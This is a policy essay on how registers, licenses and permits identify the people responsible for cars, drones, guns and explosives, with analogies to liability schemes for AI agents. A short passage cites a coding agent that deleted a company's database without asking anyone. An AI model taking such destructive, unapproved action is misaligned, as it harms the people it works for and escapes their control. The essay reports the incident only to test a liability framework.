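States also have to decide how to record automated cars in their ordinary registers. AAMVA, the association of motor vehicle agencies, made voluntary recommendations in its *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024). It uses the engineering body SAE's scale, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). AAMVA recommends that states label level 4 and 5 vehicles with the standard words "Automated Driving System" on the title or registration, and make the information available to other states.

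Keeping that entry accurate may be harder than making it. The vehicle identification number contains no code for automation, and manufacturers can add or remove driving features overnight with a software update. An owner may also let a subscription to those features lapse, or have another company fit a self-driving kit. AAMVA asks whoever fits or removes the technology to notify the state, but if the agency never receives the notice, it will keep listing the car as it was.

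AAMVA sees little benefit in special plates for automated cars if the registration already shows that the car is automated. Plates can be stolen or hidden in a crash, and police already see many plate designs. AAMVA prefers permanent labels in several places, inside and outside the car, so that rescue crews can recognize an automated vehicle from any side.

AAMVA recommends a blue-green lamp that lights up while the automated system is in control, because a label cannot show whether the software or the person is driving at that moment. An officer who sees somebody texting behind the wheel would then know not to stop the car for distracted driving. With an automated car, the responsible party can change during a journey, a problem that did not arise under ordinary registration.

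After a crash, AAMVA wants police to have the car's data from at least the 30 seconds before the impact, including whether the system or a human was in control. Its insurance guidance leaves states to decide whether liability should pass, wholly or partly, to the driver, the manufacturer, the system's developer or the firm that installed it.

### Drone registration and Remote ID

A drone's pilot may be half a mile away and out of sight behind houses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began registering the owners of small drones in December 2015. Hobbyists pay $5 for three years and get one number, which they must put on the outside of every drone they own. People who fly for work must register each drone separately, whatever it weighs.

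Hobbyists need not register drones that weigh 250 grams or less. That threshold came from an estimate of how likely a falling drone is to kill somebody. A task force advising the FAA in 2015 took 80 joules as the energy at which a blow to the head has a 30% chance of being fatal. A 250-gram drone falling at 25 meters a second carries about that much, since ½ × 0.25 × 25² is 78 joules. The task force then assumed:

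- one failure for every 100 hours of flight;
- 10,000 people per square mile, with a fifth of them in the open; and
- a target area of 0.02 square meters for each person.

Multiplying these figures by the 30% chance of death gives fewer than one death per 20 million flight hours. The estimate is rough, but it gave the FAA a weight threshold that anyone could check on a kitchen scale. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, now sells several models that weigh 249 grams, just under the threshold.

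John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the registration rule in court. In 2012 Congress had forbidden the FAA to make any new "rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The FAA argued that it was only starting to enforce an old law that required all aircraft to be registered. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected that argument and struck down the rule as it applied to hobbyists. The court decided only that Congress had not allowed the FAA to make the rule. Congress restored registration that December in a defense bill, and in 2018 it repealed the ban on model aircraft rules.

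A number on a drone's casing is useful only after the drone has landed or crashed. The FAA therefore issued its Remote ID rule in January 2021, which gives drones the radio equivalent of a number plate. At least once a second, the drone broadcasts an identifier, its position, altitude and speed, the time, and the position of the control station. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can pick up the signal. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's position, or fly without Remote ID at approved sites. The broadcast doesn't include a name, but the FAA links the identifier to the owner in its register and gives the owner's details to police and security agencies, though not to the public.

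Unlike a car's plate, Remote ID can show an officer where a drone's operator is standing. Tyler Brennan, who owned the drone-racing shop RaceDayQuads, argued that this amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. The same appeals court upheld the rule in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022). It reasoned that people generally fly drones where others can see them, and so cannot reasonably expect the location of the drone or its controls to be private during a flight. Because Brennan had challenged the rule as a whole, the court left room for later challenges to how officials use the data in a particular case.

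The FAA began enforcing Remote ID in March 2024, which meant pilots were paying for equipment that broadcast their position. Three months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Drones: Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace*. The GAO found that many state, local and tribal police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. An officer who picked up a drone's identifier had to ask the FAA who owned it, whereas police can look up a car's owner themselves. The FAA was working on a system to give police direct access but had no plan or timetable for delivering it.

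The federal government has since tried to fix this. An executive order of June 2025 required the FAA to give federal, state and local agencies automated, real-time access to the personal details linked to Remote ID signals. In December 2025 Congress allowed trained state and local police to track and disable threatening drones, a power it had previously limited to a few federal agencies.

The FAA also proposed rules in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight, such as delivery drones. A company would need an FAA permit or certificate and would answer for its flights through a named operations supervisor rather than a licensed pilot for each drone. As in Britain's plan for driverless taxis, the company would take over duties that used to belong to the person at the controls.

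None of this helps much against a pilot who wants to stay hidden. Somebody smuggling phones into a prison can build a drone from parts, leave out the transmitter and never register. Police can also use a broadcast to locate the controls only while the drone is in the air, so the pilot may be gone when they arrive. But most people who fly too near an airport are careless rather than criminal, and a signal that leads police to them may be enough to deal with the problem.

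### Carrying the British categories over to AI agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief published by the Berlin think tank Interface with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes applying Britain's approach to AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels, according to how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can reach outside systems. It ties liability to control, so users answer for the results at the lowest levels, where they approve most of what the agent does. More of the liability moves to developers at level 5, where the agent decides and acts almost alone. The brief counts both model builders and the firms that add software tools as developers, and would often hold them jointly responsible so that a victim doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake.

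The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database is a reasonable test of the classification. It acted without asking anyone, which puts it towards the upper end of the scale. Anthropic and Cursor's maker would therefore share responsibility, and PocketOS could claim against both without first proving whose part of the system had failed. The classification would have shortened the argument over blame, but the companies were already easy to identify.

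People could dispute an agent's level. A British authorization must specify how a driver switches each self-driving feature on and off, and where it may be used. But an agent's autonomy depends on settings that its user can change from one task to the next. A user who turns off the approval step before a payment might move the agent up a level and shift liability onto the developer. The brief is also slightly inconsistent about the boundary, since its summary has responsibility starting to move to developers at level 3, but its later discussion leaves responsibility at that level with the user.

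The most important difference, which Interface acknowledges, is that Britain authorizes a vehicle before anyone may use it. Passengers can reasonably trust a car that the government has approved, but nobody has approved the agent. If less control meant less liability, people might release highly autonomous agents carelessly and expect the developer to pay. Interface therefore argues that users should keep a duty to choose and supervise their agents with care. It also concedes that driverless cars were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the Act's incentives would work.

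Authorization also identifies who is responsible. Britain will know who answers for a driverless car because a company had to apply, prove its finances and enter a public register before the car could legally move. The classification borrows that system's rules about blame but omits the procedure for identifying who is to blame. Interface also suggests registries, approval processes and labels for agents' actions, but it treats them as additions to the liability scheme, whereas in the Act everything else depends on them.

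The British category of licensed operator would transfer best to AI agents. A company that runs agents for customers could reasonably accept a duty to watch for problems, step in when something goes wrong and keep an address where officials can reach it. The self-driving entity category transfers well to a developer that keeps its model on its own servers and can correct it for everyone. It fits an open-weight model badly because the developer cannot recall or update copies that others have downloaded and altered.

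## Firearm serial numbers, dealer licenses and owner licenses

A gun maker, like the developer of an open-weight model, loses control of its product once other people have it. A gun also has no plate a witness could read from across the street. American law therefore identifies gun owners mainly through the dealers who sell to them. If police find a gun, they can use its serial number to trace the dealer who first sold it, and the dealer's records to identify the first buyer.

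The FBI followed that route in November 1963 to find the buyer of the rifle that killed President Kennedy. The serial number, C2766, led agents through an importer in New York to Klein's Sporting Goods, a mail-order shop in Chicago. Klein's had shipped the rifle to "A. Hidell" at a Dallas post office box that Lee Harvey Oswald had rented. Nobody at the shop had met Hidell or asked him for proof of identity. The Gun Control Act of 1968 stopped most mail-order sales to private buyers, required a serial number on every gun that a licensed company makes or imports, and made sellers record who bought each gun.

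### What a dealer must record

Anyone in the business of making, importing or selling guns needs a license from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws. An applicant must be at least 21, have business premises and be legally allowed to own guns. ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, lists 127,739 active licenses. Dealers held 46,072, pawnbrokers 5,929 and collectors almost 50,000.

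Every licensed business keeps an acquisition and disposition record, a running list of the guns it receives and where each one goes. A private customer must also complete Form 4473, which asks for a name, address and date of birth, and about criminal convictions and anything else that would make the sale illegal. The customer shows government-issued photo identification. The dealer adds the gun's details, requests a background check from the FBI or a state agency, and keeps the form. The FBI must destroy an approved buyer's identifying details within 24 hours, so the background check does not create a list of gun owners.

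Tracing depends on these records, and some dealers keep them badly. ATF conducted 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal year 2025, covering about one licensee in fifteen, and 4,604 of them found no violations. In the rest, the most common violation was an inaccurate, incomplete or late acquisition and disposition record, which inspectors cited 40,763 times. They recommended revoking 83 licenses. Many of the violations were probably slips such as a missing date, but one wrong digit in a serial number can end a trace.

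### One trace, from the gun to the buyer

Suppose police in Memphis find a 9-millimeter pistol under the seat of an abandoned car. A trace would usually run like this:

1. An officer enters the pistol's maker, model and serial number in eTrace, ATF's online request system.
2. ATF's National Tracing Center asks the manufacturer, which finds that it shipped the pistol to a wholesaler in Georgia in 2021.
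3. The wholesaler's records show that it sold the pistol to a gun shop in Jackson, Mississippi.
4. The shop finds the serial number in its own records and pulls out the Form 4473.
5. The center sends the Memphis police the buyer's name and address and the date of the sale.

According to ATF's *Fact Sheet* on the tracing center, many large manufacturers and wholesalers speed up traces by letting the center search their electronic records directly, though only by serial number. A small shop may have to search a paper ledger by hand.

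If the shop in Jackson has gone out of business, it had to send its records to the center within 30 days of closing. The center scans these records and held about 1.3 billion images in June 2025, according to ATF's proposed rule *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026). Nobody can search the images by buyer's name or by the text on the page, so someone has to find the right page by eye. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites ATF data showing that 46% of traces in 2023 relied on the records of closed businesses.

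ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal year 2025. According to the proposed rule, 477,401 traces succeeded that year, about 73% of the requests, although some of those traces will have begun the year before. In an October 2026 leaflet, ATF (2026) gives a rounded figure of 75% for the share of requests that give investigators a usable lead. A trace counts as successful once the center finds a buyer, so the figures don't show how often that buyer had fired the gun or how often the name led to an arrest.

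Tracing works best when the buyer and the shooter are the same person. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at an Independence Day parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his gun behind. An urgent trace identified its original purchaser as Robert Crimo III, who was previously unknown to investigators, and police arrested him within hours. This example comes from a leaflet that ATF published to show that its tracing center works, so the leaflet describes cases that ended well.

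### Private sales, thefts and old records

In July 2024, a gunman fired a rifle at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania. A trace of the rifle led to the gunman's father in Bethel Park, who had bought it and passed it on to his son the previous year. ATF agents were on their way to interview the father when colleagues sent further intelligence that identified the son, Thomas Matthew Crooks. Investigators can fairly easily get from a buyer to his son, but it is much harder to identify a stranger who bought the gun from him through an advertisement.

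Federal law doesn't require a private seller to record a sale or run a background check. The seller only has to avoid selling to someone he knows, or has good reason to believe, is barred from owning a gun. If the pistol in Memphis was privately resold twice, ATF's trace still ends with the customer in Jackson. A detective can ask that customer who bought it next, but the customer may have forgotten, moved or died. Some states require private sellers to go through a dealer, which creates another form.

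A trace can miss even a resale through a licensed shop. The center follows a gun forward from its maker, so it has no way of knowing that a pawnbroker in another state bought the gun years later and resold it. ATF used to reduce this gap by requiring dealers to report the secondhand guns they acquired if police had recovered many guns soon after those dealers sold them. Everytown says the agency suspended this program indefinitely in May 2025.

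Tracing a stolen gun leads to the victim of the theft. Dealers must report thefts and losses to ATF within 48 hours, but federal law does not require private owners to report them. An owner who sold a gun illegally can therefore tell the police that it was stolen, and the police may find it hard to prove otherwise without an earlier report to check the claim against.

Some traces may soon fail because the records no longer exist. Since August 2022, dealers have had to keep sales records for as long as they stay in business. In May 2026, ATF proposed letting dealers discard most records after 20 or 30 years and requiring the agency to destroy most of its own copies at the same age. It argued that old records cost money to keep and are becoming less important. About 27% of completed traces in fiscal year 2014 identified the buyer from records more than 20 years old, compared with 11% in 2024.

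That share fell mainly because the total number of completed traces had more than doubled. The number that needed old records fell only from 56,620 to 49,920. ATF accepts that all 49,920 would have failed under a 20-year limit, and 29,377 of them under a 30-year limit. Everytown points out that the agency did not estimate how much money dealers would save. A future government could lengthen the limit again but could not recreate destroyed records.

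### Straw buyers

A straw buyer fills out the form and passes the background check for someone else, who keeps the gun. The real buyer may be unable to pass the check or, as the Center for American Progress notes, may want no paper trail connecting them to the weapon. A straw buyer hides the gun's real owner much as a Montana company hides the real owner of a car, but a straw purchase from a dealer is a crime.

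The Supreme Court decided how far that crime extends in *Abramski v. United States* (2014). Bruce Abramski, a former police officer in Virginia, offered to buy a Glock pistol for his uncle in Pennsylvania because he expected to get a police discount. The uncle sent him a check for $400. At the shop, Abramski ticked "yes" on Form 4473 to confirm that he was the actual buyer, despite a warning on the form that someone acquiring a gun on another person's behalf was not the actual buyer. He then transferred the pistol to his uncle through a licensed dealer in Pennsylvania, where the uncle passed a background check. Both men could lawfully own guns, and the Pennsylvania dealer had recorded the uncle's name.

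The Court nevertheless voted five to four to uphold Abramski's conviction for making a false statement. Justice Kagan wrote that the dealer's duties to check identity, screen the customer and record the sale would achieve little if they applied to whoever was at the counter. A man with a felony record could send a friend to buy the gun, and police tracing it later would get the friend's name. She held that the buyer, for these purposes, is the person who pays for the gun and will take it home.

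Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the law already allows similar transfers. Abramski could have bought the pistol as a gift, or bought it for himself and sold it to his uncle a week later, and either way the form would have led police to the wrong man. Scalia concluded that Congress had cared only about the person at the counter, and he noted that ATF had once considered it legal to buy a gun for somebody entitled to own one. He was right that the form often names somebody who no longer has the gun. But a weak record of later sales doesn't justify a false record of the first one, and Kagan's reading at least gives detectives an accurate place to start.

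In 2022 Congress made it a separate crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to buy a gun for someone when the buyer knows or should know that the person is barred from having one or intends to commit a serious crime with it. Prosecutors would still have to charge a purchase like Abramski's as a false statement.

Each trace ends at the retail sale, but traces can still expose straw buyers because the same names recur. Dealers must also tell ATF when they sell two or more handguns to one customer within five business days. In 2023, a dealer in Atlanta reported young men paying cash for military-style guns in bulk. ATF's traces led to other shops that had sold the same kind of weapon, to more straw buyers, and eventually to a group smuggling guns to Mexican cartels. Agents traced about 116 guns. The man in charge directed the purchases from a Georgia state prison, so no dealer could have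 met him.

### Guns without serial numbers

A homemade gun may have no serial number, no maker's records and no first sale. Federal law has long allowed people to make guns for their own use without marking them. By the 2010s companies were selling kits with nearly everything needed for a pistol, including a frame that the customer finished by drilling a few holes and trimming some plastic. The sellers treated the kits as parts rather than guns, so they didn't add serial numbers or run background checks.

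Police submitted about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" to ATF for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures the Supreme Court cited in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The government told the Court that trying to trace them had been "almost entirely futile".

In 2022 ATF made a rule that applied the Gun Control Act to kits that a customer could readily turn into a working gun. Companies selling the kits would need a license and have to add serial numbers and keep the usual records. The Supreme Court voted seven to two to reject a challenge from kit makers and gun owners, who argued that Congress had regulated weapons and not collections of parts. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that the Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and cited a kit that somebody had built into a pistol in 21 minutes. He added that people often name an unfinished thing after what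 it will become, as when they call a flat-pack box from IKEA a table. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that Congress could have covered parts that are easy to convert into the frame of a gun, but had not.

The Court rejected only the claim that the rule was invalid in every application, and Gorsuch accepted that some kits might be too incomplete to count as firearms. The rule also works only where there is a seller. Someone who prints a frame at home from a downloaded design, or cuts one from a block of aluminum, buys nothing that a dealer would have to record. Open-weight AI models likewise leave investigators without a seller's record.

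### The ban on a federal register

Congress has forbidden ATF to build a single database of gun sales, which would let it trace the Memphis pistol in seconds. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 amended the Gun Control Act to bar any new rule requiring dealers to send their records to a government facility. The text in the US Code (2018) also rules out "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions". An adjacent sentence preserves ATF's power to ask about a particular gun during a criminal investigation, which is why tracing is legal.

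The Congressional Research Service (2022) counts four federal provisions against a national gun register. Gun owners' groups wanted these provisions because they feared that the government could use a list of owners to confiscate guns. Under the present system, officials can trace a gun to a person but cannot look up which guns a person has. Detectives therefore cannot check a federal record to find out whether someone they are about to arrest has a rifle at home.

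Some gun owners suspect that the 1.3 billion scanned images amount to a register. ATF's director, Robert Cekada, told the Senate in February 2026 that the agency keeps them for traces and does not organize them as a comprehensive register of guns or owners. The Government Accountability Office reviewed ATF's records in 2016 and found that the agency mainly complied with the limits. ATF gave gun owners' suspicion as one reason for its proposal to destroy old records.

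Dealers' scattered records can occasionally identify a gun's buyer when a central system does not. After a gunman killed eleven people in Los Angeles County in January 2023, police searched for his gun in California's own system and found nothing. ATF traced the gun through the trade, identified the buyer as Huu Can Tran, and matched him to a vehicle registered in his name. Police found the vehicle in Torrance the next day with Tran inside.

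### The National Firearms Act register

The federal government has kept a register of some weapons since 1934, when Congress passed the National Firearms Act in response to Prohibition gangsters. The act covers machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, silencers, "destructive devices" such as grenades, and a miscellaneous group that includes guns disguised as pens. It imposed a $200 tax, worth about $5,000 today, on making or transferring most of these items.

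*Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, describes how the register works. The seller of a silencer applies to ATF for permission to transfer it. The buyer supplies fingerprints, a photograph, a date of birth and a home address, and sends a copy of the application to the local police chief. The buyer may not take the silencer home until ATF approves. Someone who makes such a weapon goes through an equivalent process, according to a notice in the Federal Register, and ATF's approval of the application also enters the applicant in the register.

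The central record therefore shows the name and address of the person entitled to have each item, and every lawful sale updates it. That includes a private sale between neighbors, which would leave no federal record if the item were an ordinary pistol. Possessing an unregistered item is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The process also screens the owner. ATF received more than 1.4 million applications in fiscal year 2025 and collected $177 million in tax on making and transferring weapons.

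Congress then removed the tax for most of the items. A budget law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025 set it at $0 from January 1, 2026 for silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and the miscellaneous group. The tax on machine guns and destructive devices is still $200. Congress left the registration rules unchanged. A coalition of gun owners, companies and associations sued the day the President signed the law, and fifteen states joined the suit.

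They argued that the register had lost its legal basis. The US Congress may legislate only under powers that the Constitution lists, and in 1934 it relied on its power to tax. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1937 as a use of that power. On August 5, 2026, Judge James Hendrix in Texas agreed that rules meant to help collect a tax were no longer valid once the tax raised no money. He declined to uphold them under Congress's power over interstate commerce, because Congress had not invoked that power for this Act. He did not decide whether registration also violates the right to bear arms.

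Hendrix's order protected only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers. *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock, 2026), published on Everytown's news site, reports that the Justice Department did not ask for a stay in the week he allowed. Other challenges to the Act were still pending, including one in Missouri. The department then decided not to appeal, and on October 9 it announced that it would stop enforcing registration of these items for nearly everybody. *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (Richer, 2026) reports that the exception is for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws depend on the federal process. An ATF letter quoted in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026) says that the agency will run the scheme for these items "on a voluntary basis".

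Under voluntary registration, owners who don't register are relying on future officials not to enforce the law. In an interview reported in *ATF Director Courts the Firearms Industry in Series of Interviews* (Fedeli, 2026), Cekada said that having an unregistered item is "technically" still a violation because nobody has repealed the Act. He also warned that a new attorney general could rescind the policy and start enforcing the law again.

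The register will become less useful. It will still hold millions of entries, but a listed owner may have sold a silencer without telling anyone, and people who intend to misuse one are the least likely to register it voluntarily. The dealer's ordinary duties remain because they come from the Gun Control Act, which does rest on the commerce power. A silencer buyer must still complete Form 4473 and pass a background check. Police who recover a silencer can trace it to that first sale, as they would a pistol, but may be unable to identify later owners.

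### Permits to buy handguns in Connecticut and Missouri

Federal law requires gun dealers to have a license, and around a dozen states also require buyers to get a permit from the police or another authority before buying a handgun. The best-known research on these state laws compares what happened when Connecticut introduced a permit requirement and when Missouri abolished one.

Since October 1995, anyone buying a handgun in Connecticut, even from a private seller, has needed a certificate or permit. Applicants must be at least 21, complete a safety course and pass a background check. In a 2015 study in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Rudolph, Stuart, Vernick and Webster estimated the law's effect by comparing Connecticut with a weighted mix of other states whose gun homicides had followed much the same path before 1995. Over the first ten years, Connecticut had an estimated 40%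 fewer gun homicides than this comparison group, or about 296 fewer deaths. Homicides by other means showed no similar drop, as one would expect if the permit law was responsible.

This method depends on the quality of the substitute. Rhode Island made up most of it, and a run of bad years in such a small state could make Connecticut's law look better than it was. The country's homicide rate was also falling quickly in the late 1990s. McCourt and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to 2017 and found a smaller reduction, about 28%.

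Missouri had required handgun buyers to get a permit from the sheriff since 1921. After the legislature repealed the requirement in August 2007, people could buy handguns from private sellers without any check. Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) compared the state's homicide rates before and after the repeal with those of other states, adjusting for changes in unemployment, poverty, policing and imprisonment. They estimated that the gun homicide rate was 23% higher in 2008 to 2010 than it would have been with the permit requirement. Using police data up to 2012, they estimated a 16% increase in all murders. These estimates imply 55 to 63 more killings a year.

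ATF trace data suggest a possible explanation. The share of Missouri's traced crime guns first sold by Missouri dealers rose from about 56% in 2006 to about 72% in 2012. Apparently, people who once had to get guns from another state could now get them in Missouri.

Missouri also widened its self-defense law in 2007, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the permit. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019) addressed a separate problem, that national trends might affect violent and peaceful states differently. They compared Missouri with two groups of states, one that started with higher gun homicide rates and one that started with lower rates. Missouri's rate rose relative to both.

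The two cases are more convincing together than apart, since one state added a permit, the other dropped one, and homicides moved in the direction researchers expected each time. But these are only two states, and Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University worked on all of the studies. RAND, a research institute that reviews the evidence on gun laws, gives less weight to single-state studies because some other local change could explain the result. In the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, RAND gave its highest rating to the evidence on several policies, including laws that require owners to keep guns away from children, but not to the evidence on licensing. Permit requirements probably save some lives, but how many is still uncertain.

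### Screening people and naming them

All of these studies measure deaths, and none measures whether police identified more killers. They are evidence that permits keep guns from some dangerous people, but not that permits help anyone find the person responsible afterwards.

A permit office's records show who may buy a gun, but not necessarily which guns they bought or whether they bought any. A list of 200,000 permit holders therefore does little to help a detective trace a recovered pistol. To link the pistol to a buyer, the state must also record the sale, as Connecticut does by requiring sellers to report each handgun transfer. This makes Connecticut's results harder to interpret, because its law both screened buyers and recorded their purchases, and either could have discouraged criminals.

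Licensing can still make the recorded name more reliable. Where applicants must appear in person and give fingerprints, a false identity is harder to use, and a straw buyer has to deceive a police officer as well as a shopkeeper. This will deter some people from buying guns for others.

Illinois requires gun owners to hold an identification card, and Robert Crimo III, the Highland Park killer, had one. He applied at 19, a few months after police had taken knives from his home because a relative said he had threatened to kill everyone there. At that age he needed a parent to sponsor him, and his father signed. The screening failed, but police used the gun's serial number and the dealer's record to identify him within hours of the shooting. In 2023 his father pleaded guilty to reckless conduct for helping him get the card and was sentenced to 60 days in jail. Requiring a sponsor therefore creates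 a second person who can be held responsible.

### Canada's long-gun register

Canada introduced owner licensing and a general gun register together, and later abandoned most of the register but kept the licensing. It had registered handguns since 1934. The Firearms Act of 1995 required all gun owners to get a license and register their rifles and shotguns. The license required background checks and safety training. The register linked each gun to a licensed owner, and eventually listed about seven million rifles and shotguns.

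The government had told Parliament that the program would cost C$119 million, and that fees would cover all but C$2 million. In December 2002 the Auditor General, Sheila Fraser, reported that costs would pass C$1 billion by 2005, while fees would bring in about C$140 million. Opponents quoted the C$1 billion figure for years as the price of the long-gun register, though it covered the whole program, including licensing. By the end the register was fairly cheap to run. A 2010 evaluation for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) estimated that ending long-gun registration would save between about C$1 million and C$4 million a year. Most of the money had been spent on building the system, and abolishing the register could not recover it.

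The two sides also disagreed about whether police really used the register. Supporters, including the Canadian Association of Chiefs of Police, said officers searched the system more than 10,000 times a day. Critics replied that many of those searches were automatic, because some police computers queried the firearms database whenever an officer looked up a name or address. They also said criminals don't register guns, so an officer who saw no guns listed at an address could not assume there were none. In a 2012 study of homicides from 1974 to 2008, Caillin Langmann, an emergency physician, found no significant benefit from Canada's gun laws, including the register.

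Homicide rates are again a poor measure of whether a register helps to identify people, because a register can do that without preventing a killing. In March 2005 James Roszko shot dead four RCMP officers on a farm near Mayerthorpe, Alberta, and then killed himself. One of the guns at the scene was a rifle whose registered owner, the grandfather of a man named Shawn Hennessey, had not been there. The register entry helped investigators establish that Hennessey and his brother-in-law had given Roszko the rifle and driven him to the farm. Both pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

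Canada's Parliament abolished long-gun registration in April 2012 and ordered the records destroyed. Quebec sued to keep its residents' records, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the province 5–4 in 2015. Quebec then built its own register, which opened in 2018.

Canada still licensed gun owners after it abolished the long-gun registry, but abolition had also weakened licensing, which attracted less attention. Private sellers no longer had to check that a buyer's license was valid, as long as they had no reason to think it wasn't. Since May 2022, sellers have had to confirm the license with a federal registrar before handing over a rifle or shotgun. The registrar gives them a reference number but doesn't record which gun they sold. Shops must also keep sales records for at least 20 years, roughly as American dealers did before 2022. Outside Quebec, a Canadian detective who finds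 a hunting rifle can trace it to the shop that sold it and ask the first buyer where it went.

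## Federal explosives permits

The federal government tries to control who gets explosives, because an explosion usually destroys any number printed on them and police can rarely trace them the way they trace a recovered rifle. A company needs a license or permit to buy dynamite. It must also give ATF the names of the managers who direct its use of explosives and of the employees who will handle them.

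Most buyers are businesses such as quarries, mines, road builders and fireworks display companies. ATF's *Explosives in the United States* (2025) reports that Americans used just under 3.2 billion pounds of explosives in 2022. That is nearly ten pounds per person.

Congress passed the federal explosives statute, chapter 40 of title 18 of the US Code, in 1970 after a wave of bombings. ATF's rules are in Part 555 of title 27 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover blasting explosives, detonators and the large fireworks used in professional displays. They exempt consumer fireworks, small-arms ammunition and up to 50 pounds of black powder for antique guns.

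### What changed for in-state buyers in 2003

Before 2003, a buyer needed a federal permit only if the explosives crossed a state line. A Kansas farmer who wanted dynamite to clear tree stumps could go to a Kansas dealer, show identification and sign a form declaring that the law did not bar him from having it. ATF ran no background check on him, and the dealer kept the form. Some states required their own permit, while others required very little.

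The Safe Explosives Act, which Congress passed in November 2002 as part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security, ended this exception. *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (Federal Register, 2003) records that a House committee wanted everyone who obtained explosives, "even for limited use," to have a federal license or permit. ATF told the industry in a newsletter that in-state buyers would need one from May 24, 2003. Dealers may now sell only to license or permit holders, and a person who knowingly receives explosives without a license or permit can go to prison for up to ten years.

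The Act also barred three more groups from having explosives: most foreign citizens without permanent residence, people dishonorably discharged from the military, and Americans who had renounced their citizenship. Federal law already barred people convicted of a felony or under indictment for one, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, and people whom a court had committed to a mental institution.

ATF put the Act into effect through interim rules in 2003. It finalized them on September 25, 2026, after reviewing comments submitted in 2003, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The final rules took effect on October 26.

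### Fees, terms and the limited permit

A company needs a license to make, import or deal in explosives, but only a permit if it just buys and uses them. The numbers below come from ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*.

| Type | Fee for a new applicant | Term | Active in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's license | $200 | 3 years | 2,006 |
| Importer's license | $200 | 3 years | 582 |
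| Dealer's license | $200 | 3 years | 771 |
| User permit | $100 | 3 years | 5,576 |
| Limited permit | $25 | 1 year | 20 |

Congress created the limited permit for people like the Kansas farmer. The holder may buy explosives only in his own state, at most six times a year. ATF enforces the cap with paper coupons. The holder gets six with the permit and must give one to the seller at each purchase. The seller then sends the coupon to ATF with a report of the sale. ATF therefore learns of every purchase by the smallest customers, while the records of a quarry's much larger orders normally stay with the quarry and its supplier.

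Few people want a limited permit. ATF (2023) counted 50 in fiscal year 2022, and three years later there were 20. A limited permit costs $49 over three years, including renewals at $12 each, while a user permit costs $100 for the same period and allows unlimited purchases in any state. Applicants for either permit must undergo a background check and have somewhere lawful to store the explosives, so the limited permit doesn't save much trouble either. Some occasional users probably gave up on explosives or now hire a contractor who has a permit.

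### The company, its responsible persons and its employees

Suppose a company with 60 employees runs a limestone quarry and needs a federal explosives permit. The permit is in the company's name and covers its purchases, storage and use of explosives. Before issuing the permit, ATF checks that the company has suitable premises and storage and has not willfully broken the explosives laws. ATF has 90 days to decide on an application.

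The people who run a company may have criminal records that the company itself does not, so ATF also checks them. The U.S. Code defines a "responsible person" as someone with the power to direct the company's management and policies on explosives. At the quarry, this might include the owner, the president and the site manager, but a finance director with no say over explosives would not count. Each responsible person sends ATF fingerprints, a photograph and identifying details.

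The employees who will possess explosives are a larger group. They may include the blasters, the driver who takes cartridges to the rock face and the storekeeper. Possession also covers control without physical contact, so a foreman who keeps the keys to the explosives store counts even if he never handles explosives. Employees send ATF a questionnaire with details including their full name, date and place of birth, home address, telephone numbers, citizenship and position in the business, but they don't have to give fingerprints or a photograph. The quarry's bookkeeper and truck mechanics don't need clearance if they have no access to explosives.

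ATF checks both groups against the list of people whom the law bars from possessing explosives, following the procedure in its *Background checks and clearances*. If it finds no match, it issues a letter of clearance. If it finds that someone is barred, it notifies the employer and the person and explains how to appeal. The employer must then keep that person away from explosives.

Responsible persons get a stricter identity check than employees because they submit fingerprints, which can expose someone applying under another name. An employee with a good false identity is more likely to pass. A licensing scheme for high-capability AI agents could likewise cover the company, its decision-makers and its hands-on staff separately, and would have to decide how carefully to check each group.

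ATF's list of a company's staff can be out of date because the company has 30 days to report a new responsible person or a new employee who will possess explosives. A blaster may therefore work for several weeks before ATF receives his name. In fiscal year 2025, inspectors cited companies 46 times for reporting such changes late or not at all. This was the third most common explosives violation, though still a rare one.

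The federal checks establish only who someone is and that the law doesn't forbid them to have explosives, not whether they can set off a blast safely. Many states separately examine and certify blasters, much as they test drivers.

### One case of explosives, from factory to blast site

A factory in Missouri makes a case of explosive cartridges for the limestone quarry. The manufacturer has to mark the case and every cartridge with its name, the place of manufacture, and the date and shift. ATF's *Identification Markings Placed on Imported Explosive Materials and Miscellaneous Amendments* (2005) extended the marking duty to importers. The thousands of cartridges from one shift all carry the same marks, whereas no two guns from one maker should share a serial number.

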